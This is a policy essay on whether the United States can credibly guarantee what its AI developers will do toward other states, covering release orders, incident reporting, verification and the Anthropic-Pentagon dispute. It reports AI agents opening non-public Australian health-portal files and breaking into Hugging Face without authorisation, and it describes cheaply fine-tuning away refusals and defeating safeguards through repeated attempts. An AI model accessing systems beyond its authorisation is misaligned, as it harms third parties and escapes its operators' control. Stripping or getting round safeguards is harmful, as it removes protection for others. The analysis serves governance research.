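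China could probably force a developer to stop more reliably than the United States could, because the developer would have little hope of winning in court. That makes Beijing's promises about its companies more believable but the companies' own promises less so, as Huawei found when it offered Britain a "no-spy" agreement.

A forgoing state would also find it easier to observe the American government's actions than China's. Within two weeks of the order to Anthropic, Bloomberg had published Lutnick's letter, members of Congress had written to Commerce about the order, and a customer had sued. In July a congressional committee questioned a senior Commerce official about it. A similar order in China might never become public.

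### Stopping a release and supervising a company

Almost everything about the June case made compliance easy. Fable was a publicly available service running on computers that Anthropic controlled, so the company could switch it off in an evening and its customers could confirm that it had. The government had to make only one decision and needed no inspectors.

The order left both sets of weights with Anthropic, whose American staff could lawfully keep using them. If Lutnick had instead told the company never to use Mythos 5 against a particular country, his department would have found the order far harder to enforce. It would have needed to know who could run the model, whether anyone had made a version without safeguards, where the copies were, and what AI agents were doing with them inside the company. It would also have needed to keep checking for as long as that country stayed out of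 frontier AI, perhaps for decades. The penalty *F* would be as large as in June, but the probability of catching a breach, *p*, might be very low.

The executive order does little about models that a developer keeps for its own use. Its 30-day access period is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so a developer that kept its best model in-house would never have to start that period. The break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 happened during an internal test, so no control on releases would have prevented it.

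Governments supervise private companies continuously in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every working nuclear power plant in the US, and bank examiners work more or less full-time with the largest banks. These inspectors and examiners have a right of entry, technical training and the power to order changes. No federal agency has a comparable mandate over AI developers.

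Such a mandate would help but would not be enough. Federal Reserve examiners found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in March 2023, and the Fed's own review concluded that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Examiners of an AI developer could easily be as slow, especially if the company was important to the armed forces and the only people in danger lived abroad.

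For now, the United States could make a fairly credible promise that its developers will not release a certain model or supply it to certain customers, but it would have much less to support a promise about what they do with their systems internally.

### Access that a government can take back

The same power threatens positive assurances. Suppose the home government had promised another state access to American models in return for giving up its own. In June 2026 that state would have lost Fable overnight and waited at least eighteen days to get it back, through no fault of its own or the developer's.

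Close allies also lost access to the two models, which held back their ability to defend their networks, according to Axios. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", HEAL Security reported. Some access returned on 26 June, first to American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official whom Congress questioned in July, said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). Diplomats could therefore spend years negotiating a promise of access that another department could quickly suspend without consulting them.

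Buying from several American developers would not solve this, because one government can send the same letter to all of them. The problem also arises outside AI. In April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, the Trump administration asked 3M to stop exporting American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected publicly, and a few days later the two sides agreed that exports could continue while the company brought in more respirators from its factories in China. Canada kept its supply largely because 3M could offer Washington those extra respirators, but an AI developer might have nothing comparable to offer.

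Running the model on the forgoing state's own computers would prevent a sudden shutdown. But American export law covers a transfer of weights more clearly than it covers remote access, so the Commerce Department could more easily block the delivery. Even after delivery, the home government could cut off updates, and the copy would soon fall behind the newest models.

The assurance could also limit the home government's power to withdraw access. The government might agree to give six months' notice of any new licence requirement and to pay compensation if it acted sooner. It would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, the reason it gave in June without providing details. A forgoing state would therefore be wise to keep an older model on its own computers, good enough for its hospitals and power companies to rely on if it lost the promised access.

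## Would the government know of a breach in time to stop it?

Officials learned of the weakness in Fable in June 2026 because Amazon's chief executive told them. A government can order a developer to stop only after it finds out that there is something to stop, and by then the damage may be done. Suppose the developer takes *t*<sub>1</sub> to notice a breach and *t*<sub>2</sub> to report it, and the government takes *t*<sub>3</sub> to make the developer stop. If the harm is complete after time *T*, the government prevents it only when:

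*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub> + *t*<sub>3</sub> < *T*

In June *t*<sub>3</sub> was less than two days, counting from the warning to the shutdown. The other two delays depend mostly on the developer.

### Discoveries that companies reported

On 2 December 2026 American officials announced that AI companies had told them of recent discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's codes and breaks those of other countries, attributed the discoveries to "frontier SI companies". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Neither the government nor the companies published the discoveries, and a US official declined to say which companies had made them, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing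 AI and Quantum Advances*.

The government issued two statements that day. In the first, the NSA and two other agencies jointly said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in use. In the second, the NSA on its own described a "significant threat", but it was referring to a combined danger, part of which it had been warning about for years. Its full sentence, which appears in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, puts the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing".

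The two statements are compatible, because a threat can be significant without being both immediate and widespread. The joint statement does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow. The NSA was also addressing a more specialised audience, the operators of the government's most sensitive networks. It told them to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Its guidance listed several cryptographic methods that operators should find and remove, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies widely use, but did not claim that anyone had broken them. It also told operators to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

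Anthropic's published work on encryption is separate, though the timing made the two easy to confuse. On 30 November the company released results on lattice-based cryptography, which hides information in many-dimensional grids of points and underlies several post-quantum standards. Its models had found a new way for a quantum computer, in theory, to attack some of the problems this cryptography relies on.

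The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the result is important to mathematicians but no danger to current systems. The lattices are made of structured components, each of size *n*. If the number of components stays fixed, the time the attack needs grows as *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup>, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected, so making the components larger would add less security than they had believed. But the current standards keep *n* at 256 and add components to become stronger. Even against the smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need far less computation and are still nowhere near practical. The group recommended continuing the move to these standards.

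A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed this on 3 December. He said the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026).

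Developers told the government about both the unnamed discoveries and the lattice results, which it would badly want to know about. Anthropic shared drafts of its lattice results with officials and independent cryptographers before releasing them, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). These disclosures support the view that a government can answer for its companies. But the companies had good reason to disclose because they depend on encryption themselves, and eight of them publicly supported the government's advice. A developer running an operation against a foreign country for a paying client would have a strong reason to hide it from the government.

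Companies also made decisions about this research that a government might have expected to make. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told his researchers to stop using its models to attack encryption, because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet". The Information reported this, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. If the report is right, OpenAI began work of obvious value to spies, and one of its own executives decided to stop it.

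### What a forgoing state could have known

In November, a government without access to American secrets would have had mostly rumours to go on. On the 24th, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he had heard many rumours of a fast method for factoring large numbers. Such a method would all but break RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems. Aaronson did not know how much to believe the rumours, but he was "virtually certain" that the laboratories were holding back something important for cryptography. He later struck the comment out. Four days after it appeared, an app developer posted that a laboratory had cracked RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard this from a few people.

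The laboratories stayed silent. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called their silence "a clown show", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). When Anthropic's results came out, they had nothing to do with RSA. A state that had given up its own programme and took the rumours literally might have concluded that the United States could already read its diplomatic cables, and perhaps that giving up the programme had been foolish.

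After 2 December the government would have known that some encryption in use was weaker than people had thought, but not which kind or by how much. Matthew Prince, who runs the American internet company Cloudflare, probably knew more than most foreign ministers. He said his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details.

Close allies were better informed. Whitehouse said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Germany's cybersecurity agency told AFP only that "it cannot be ruled out" that AI could undermine current encryption, though Washington may have told it more in private. A forgoing state would want to know in advance whether it would be told, as Britain was, and would be unwise to assume that it would.

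British officials tried to calm the public. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported that the government agreed with the American agencies that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security". This is reassuring for people worried about their bank accounts, but much less so for a forgoing state, whose main worry is other states.

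The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later, and CBS News points out that American intelligence agencies do the same. If an American developer found a way to break the encryption, the United States could therefore read years of a forgoing state's messages. Spying of this kind would probably not breach a promise not to attack, coerce or threaten. But if the messages showed how far the forgoing state would yield in a negotiation, the United States could coerce it more effectively.

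The NSA once exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling the company. Hackers then stole the NSA's tool, and others used it in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England. In December 2026 the agency instead urged operators to upgrade, and American officials gave similar advice to everyone else. If foreigners follow that advice, the NSA will be able to read less of their traffic, so it seems to have put defence first this time.

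A forgoing state can also protect itself against an attack without knowing how it works. The NCSC advises organisations to finish the most urgent parts of the move to post-quantum cryptography by 1 January 2031, and about 70% of British internet traffic already has this protection. An assurance could require the home government to tell the forgoing state privately which methods to replace, and by when. The home government would be far less willing to explain how the attack works, because someone could use the explanation to carry it out.

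### Harm that nobody ordered

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, though no government had decided that it should. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal.

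Under the ordinary rules of attribution, the agent's act would probably not count as an act of the United States, though a special clause could make the home government answerable for it. Even then, opening files may not amount to an attack, and it is certainly neither coercion nor a threat. Unless the assurance specifically mentions unauthorised access to the forgoing state's computers, an incident like this one might not count as a breach.

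Australia is also one of America's closest allies, so it has little reason to think that Washington would send an AI agent to search its health records. A forgoing state with worse relations with Washington might find it much harder to dismiss the same intrusion as an accident.

The timing of the July break-in by OpenAI's models is more discouraging. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

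In the formula, *T* was about two days and *t*<sub>1</sub> was nine. Neither a law requiring OpenAI to report within the hour nor a government that acted as quickly as it had in June would have changed the outcome. The victim noticed before the developer did. A duty to report is therefore only as useful to a forgoing state as the developer's own monitoring, so an assurance should require the home government to set standards for both reporting and monitoring.

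### What developers have to report

Federal law seems to impose no general duty on AI developers to report harm that their systems do to others. Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary cooperation, and President Biden's requirement that developers report large training runs ended with his order. Several narrower rules apply to similar cases but don't fully cover this kind of harm.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a federal law of 2022, provides for organisations to report, within 72 hours, serious cyber incidents that they suffer. If an agent broke into an American power company, the company would have to report it. A power company in the forgoing state would have no such duty, and might not know whom to call. Securities rules require listed companies to disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. These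 rules now apply to Anthropic, which recently went public, but they concern intrusions into a company's own systems. A breach of a small country's health records also might not matter much to Anthropic's shareholders.

Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, a risk that controls on releases would not reveal. But most of the incidents covered by California's law involve death, injury or the danger of a catastrophe, so the Medicare intrusion would probably not qualify. The office may pass reports to the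 federal government, but the law does not provide for telling foreign governments. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours.

The European Union gets reports directly from American developers rather than through the US government. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The EU can insist on this because developers want to sell to its roughly 450 million people. A smaller forgoing state would have less bargaining power, though it could ask for the same deadlines in return for giving up its programme.

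### Judging what the reports mean

Officials then have to understand what a developer tells them. The government's main civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a small part of the Commerce Department. It evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. Published figures for its budget range from $10 million to $15 million a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends about $950 million a year, more than sixty times as much.

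By a rough estimate, such a budget would buy little supervision. Assuming each employee costs $250,000 a year, the centre could employ between 40 and 60 people if it spent its whole budget on staff. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes about five people, allowing for weekends and leave. Doing this at each of five developers would take 25 people, or around half the staff, and leave the rest to do all the testing.

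The government also has expertise outside the centre. The NSA runs classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and it currently has far more money than the centre and many of the country's best mathematicians. But it is also one of the agencies most likely to use those abilities against foreigners. A forgoing state would have more confidence in a supervisor like the centre, which has no use for the systems it supervises.

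Even excellent experts need time to assess a threat. Anthropic shared its lattice results with several leading cryptographers on 16 November, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group published an initial assessment two weeks later. The group had the full mathematical argument and used AI models to help estimate the resources the attack would need. Officials with an incomplete report of an ongoing intrusion would have much less information, and might have only hours to respond.

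### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States each have reason to fear an accident involving the other's companies. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up what the Chinese foreign ministry called a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. However, the summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

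The two leaders were to take the idea further at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Expectations were modest. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP that the main questions were how the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line.

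The problem raised by Wu's second question has occurred before. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing declined. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible American missile. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. An AI channel would need someone at each end who could quickly reach both the military and the developers.

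Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to The Straits Times, that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the breach was not a deliberate attack. A denial proves little, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too.

A prompt warning is better evidence, since an attacker rarely wants to alert its victim. An invented example shows how much it could help. Suppose a state finds an American developer's agent in its power network and initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington sent it. Suppose also that Washington would give a warning within a day in half of all accidents, but in only 5% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. If a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls to about 2%:

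(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.02

If no warning arrives, the chance of an attack rises to about 32%. But if Washington seldom hears of accidents in time, and so would give a warning in only 5% of accidents, as in attacks, the chance of an attack stays at 20% whether or not a warning arrives. A hotline helps tell accidents from attacks only if each government usually knows what its own companies' systems are doing, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that a developer itself may not know for a week.

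After the first call, the accused government could offer the developer's records of what the agent was told to do, let foreign investigators question the developer's engineers, and show that the developer had shut the agent down. The records would be the most useful evidence, but a government with power over the developer could order it to falsify them. They would be much more convincing if someone outside that government's control had been able to check them from the start.

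A forgoing state would not be a party to the channel between Washington and Beijing, so it would need its own. It would probably also need an agreement on what evidence the home government would hand over, since it would have fewer ways to detect a breach itself.

### What outsiders could verify inside a developer

The most detailed study of such checks is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and a large group of colleagues led from Oxford. It examines which AI agreements states could verify, meaning that each state could assess whether the others were complying. The researchers deliberately made the task hard by assuming that developers could spread training across many small data centres, that better algorithms would quickly increase what a given number of chips could do, and that armies and spies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might also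 have to cover.

Without anyone's cooperation, a state can use satellites to spot the construction of data centres and power stations, and its spies may learn more. But these methods don't reliably reveal what the computers are doing, so checking rules on training or use requires help from the state being inspected. The researchers concentrate on chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms.

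Under one scheme, the inspected state would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in its data centres. Both sides would also build and check a separate data centre, which could run computations on confidential material without revealing it. In principle, a foreign government could then learn that a developer had followed the agreed rules without seeing its weights or its customers' data.

The study's ratings can be matched roughly to the parts of an exchange of assurances.

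| Part of the exchange | Closest agreement in the study | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying chips to the forgoing state | Sharing specialised AI chips | Yes, if the supplier accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| A joint project with allies and companies | Pooling resources | Yes | Yes |
| Rules on what developers run | Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
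| Early warning of a dangerous event | Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Limits on AI in weapons | Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The third row is the most important for an assurance that covers developers. Harack and colleagues think that states could within a few years verify rules on computation in data centres, but only if they make a serious effort to build the equipment. A state that gave up its AI programme now would have to rely on trust during those years, while its own ability to resume declined. It could reduce this risk by giving up its programme in stages, each beginning only after the equipment it depended on was installed and working.

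The rating also applies to rules that can be expressed in terms of computation. A limit on the size of training runs is easy to express this way, and perhaps so is a requirement to run only approved models with their safeguards on. A ban on using AI to attack a particular country is much harder to express, because an inspector would need to know who was asking a model to find software flaws and what they did with the answer after it left the data centre.

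There is a precedent for letting foreign inspectors into a private company. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an agreement that new verification methods helped make possible. Under that treaty, Soviet inspectors lived near a missile plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the American company Hercules, while American inspectors watched a Soviet plant at Votkinsk. Both arrangements lasted 13 years.

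The inspectors in Utah mainly had to watch the gates, because a banned missile could leave only on a vehicle large enough to carry it. But an AI developer could attack a foreign power network by sending only ordinary internet traffic out of its building. To detect that, inspectors would have to see inside the company's computers, which hold its trade secrets and may also be used for classified government work.

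## Could a developer hold its own government to the promise?

A developer's staff see much of its internal work that foreign inspectors may never see. If the home government decided to use the company's AI to break its assurance, staff might find out first and refuse to help. Private ownership, which has mostly looked like a weakness in the bargain so far, would then give the forgoing state some protection. In 2026 one developer refused its government something important, with mixed results.

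### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of their dispute with the company. In January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding to.

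The Pentagon had told Anthropic the previous autumn to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand general policy in a memorandum ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The memorandum also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the court said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

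Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mostly technical reasons in his emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to the radio station WFMD, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore more about who would set the limits than about what the Pentagon planned to do.

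Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th, but agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

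The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The talks continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said they were "very close". The two sides never signed it. The armed forces still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

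### The court rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not, because a deployed model does not change and the company has no access to it. The government backed away from the claim.

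The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer that refused to help its government break an assurance would probably also be asking for a court's help during a military conflict.

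On 25 September the same judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that anyone, adversary or not and whatever their motive, may manipulate a product in a way that disrupts its function. Judge Gregory Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends on what the company does, not why, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority considered manipulation a "certainty" because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds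 that the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but the Washington ruling does not stop other agencies from using Anthropic's products. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds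 Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

Michael told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His claim conflicts with Lin's account, in which only the two restrictions remained in dispute, and with RedState's report that Anthropic had allowed weapons development.

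If the Washington ruling survives, the Pentagon could exclude a company that trained its models to refuse to attack a forgoing state, because that training would be manipulation in the majority's sense. A home government that meant to keep its assurance could promise not to use the law this way, or ask Congress to amend it.

### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted the use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said its terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. The weapons clause OpenAI published applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's promised safeguards as "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting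 in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to allow all lawful uses on classified systems. Google reportedly signed a similar agreement in April, which gave it no right to veto lawful military decisions.

In principle, an "any lawful use" clause could protect a forgoing state. If the home government's assurance were a binding treaty, an attack that broke it would be unlawful, at least under international law. But the Pentagon's own lawyers would normally decide what was lawful, and the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts can enforce a treaty obligation only if the treaty is meant to work that way or Congress has passed a law to implement it. A forgoing state should therefore ask for the assurance to be written into an American statute. Even a developer that had agreed to any lawful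 use could then cite a clear legal ban when it refused to take part in a breach.

### What Anthropic did not refuse

Anthropic's two restrictions would have done very little for a forgoing state. The ban on surveillance protected Americans. The ban on autonomous weapons concerned how much control people have over an attack, so officers could have directed a strike on the forgoing state without breaking it. Anthropic also allowed offensive cyber operations, probably the most obvious way to attack another country with today's AI.

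In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record, the military used Claude in the operation. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a conversation with a software vendor. But Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Venezuela had no assurance of the kind discussed here. But a negative assurance would surely forbid seizing a head of state by force, and the developer most willing to defy the Pentagon did not oppose the operation.

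Anthropic's reason for refusing autonomous weapons may also stop applying. The company said the technology was not reliable enough, and that objection weakens as models improve. A forgoing state would need a developer that objected to the attack itself, however well the AI performed.

The dispute shows that a developer may keep a limit despite considerable risk. Anthropic told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it kept both restrictions. The punishment did not ruin the company, which went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

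### Ways to refuse, and ways around them

The simplest thing a developer can do is decline a contract, but then the government can go to another supplier. Suppose that four developers have equally good systems, and that each would independently refuse to help with a breach with probability *r*. The government fails to find a willing supplier only with probability *r*<sup>4</sup>. An earlier example assumed that refusal would prevent one government breach in four. With four suppliers, each would have to refuse about 71% of the time:

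0.71<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.25

Real decisions would not be independent of one another. Rivals that see the government punish one company may become more obedient, or their employees may press them to refuse as well.

A developer could also withdraw a service that the government already uses. SpaceX could do this in Ukraine because it ran the satellites. Anthropic couldn't have done it with the models it had supplied to the Pentagon, because Lin found that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" them after deployment and could only have withheld later versions. Even where a developer runs the model on its own computers, the government can order it to keep providing the service. While the government was banning Anthropic, Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

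A developer's staff could publicly warn of a planned attack without having any control over the model. The warning could let the forgoing state disconnect vulnerable systems, or start an argument in Congress before the attack began. But the staff would have to know about the plan, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Staff who do know may have learned of the plan through a security clearance, and would risk prison by telling anyone.

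Training a model to refuse is different because the refusal can work when nobody from the company is watching. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions in its Pentagon contract. But in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic treated this as a fault and helped to fix it. If the company had wanted the refusals to continue, the agency would have needed another model or a way to retrain this one.

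A government that has a model's weights can retrain it cheaply. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with the weights can undo the usual training that teaches a model to refuse. In a 2023 study they cite, Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. A government without the weights could try to get them by legal order, by theft, or from a contractor that hosts the model.

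A determined government could probably get around all four kinds of refusal, but doing so would take time. The Pentagon gave its own departments 180 days to remove Claude. A delay of a few weeks could ruin a surprise attack, especially if the forgoing state heard about the dispute. The same delay would matter much less to a government that planned to pressure the forgoing state over several years.

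### Respect for sovereignty in model specifications

If a company's staff can't watch every use of a model, they could try to build the assurance into the model's behaviour. Developers write model specifications, which set out how they intend their AI systems to behave, and train the systems to follow them. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred.

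Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could arrange for these specifications to include respect for other countries' sovereignty. It has already endorsed that principle in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. They think including the principle would be a useful signal even if Americans could easily get around it, and a stronger signal if the rules for changing the specifications made it hard to remove.

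The promise's value to a forgoing state would depend largely on which models the specification covered. Developers already make separate versions for national-security customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. A promise in the public version's specification would give the state almost no assurance if the military's version had a different specification.

The principle would also be hard to apply. A model that finds a flaw in a power station's software may have no information about who owns the station, or whether the user means to repair the flaw or exploit it. Someone planning an attack could divide the work into tasks that each look harmless. And states disagree about whether some actions, such as economic sanctions, violate sovereignty.

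Patell and Guest take a related idea, treaty-following AI, from work by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi. Such a system would treat a treaty's text as a limit on its actions and refuse instructions that would breach it. This should suit a forgoing state better than a general principle in a company's document, because the state's own diplomats would have negotiated the wording.

Somebody would still have to interpret those words. The Budapest Memorandum has an exception for self-defence, which Russia claimed when it invaded Ukraine. An AI system that followed the memorandum might have had to judge that claim using only what the Russian army chose to tell it. The system would offer little protection if it accepted its operator's account, but it might refuse to help with a genuine defence if it overruled the operator. The parties could have an outside tribunal settle such questions, but probably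 not during a war.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that with AI, leaders would need fewer people's cooperation. Training models to refuse could still partly offset this danger. If the government first had to get engineers to retrain a model, some of them might object or reveal the plan.

### Foreclosure guarantees

A foreclosure guarantee is much more ambitious. Patell and Guest use the term for steps a government takes now that make it extremely difficult or impossible to threaten another country's survival later. If it worked, it would solve the power-shift and type-shift problems, because it would not matter how strong the home government became or who led it.

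With AI, the guarantee could concern what systems can do or what they will do. A guarantee about capabilities would mean building systems that can't design decisive new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Since such abilities may appear as a by-product of general progress, developers would have to find and remove them. Under a guarantee about propensities, systems could keep these abilities but would never use them against other countries, whoever gave the order. Patell and Guest name four difficulties, any of which could defeat the guarantee.

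**Steering behaviour.** Nobody can yet make an AI system refuse reliably, and a government would be an unusually persistent user. If a safeguard stopped 99.9% of attempts and each attempt were independent, somebody who tried 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63

A military running the model on its own computers could make those attempts without the developer noticing.

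**Verification.** Even if the United States built only systems that refused, the forgoing state would need to be able to confirm that the systems it knew of did refuse, that nobody had since retrained them, and that there were no others. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

An AI system could refuse to plan an attack and still invent something that makes one possible. If it designed a better underwater sensor for studying the ocean, the navy could use that sensor to find submarines without any further help from AI. To prevent this, the guarantee would have to cover a great deal of ordinary science. The home government would then lose many of the benefits that made it want to lead in AI, and it might reasonably decide that the guarantee wasn't worth the loss.

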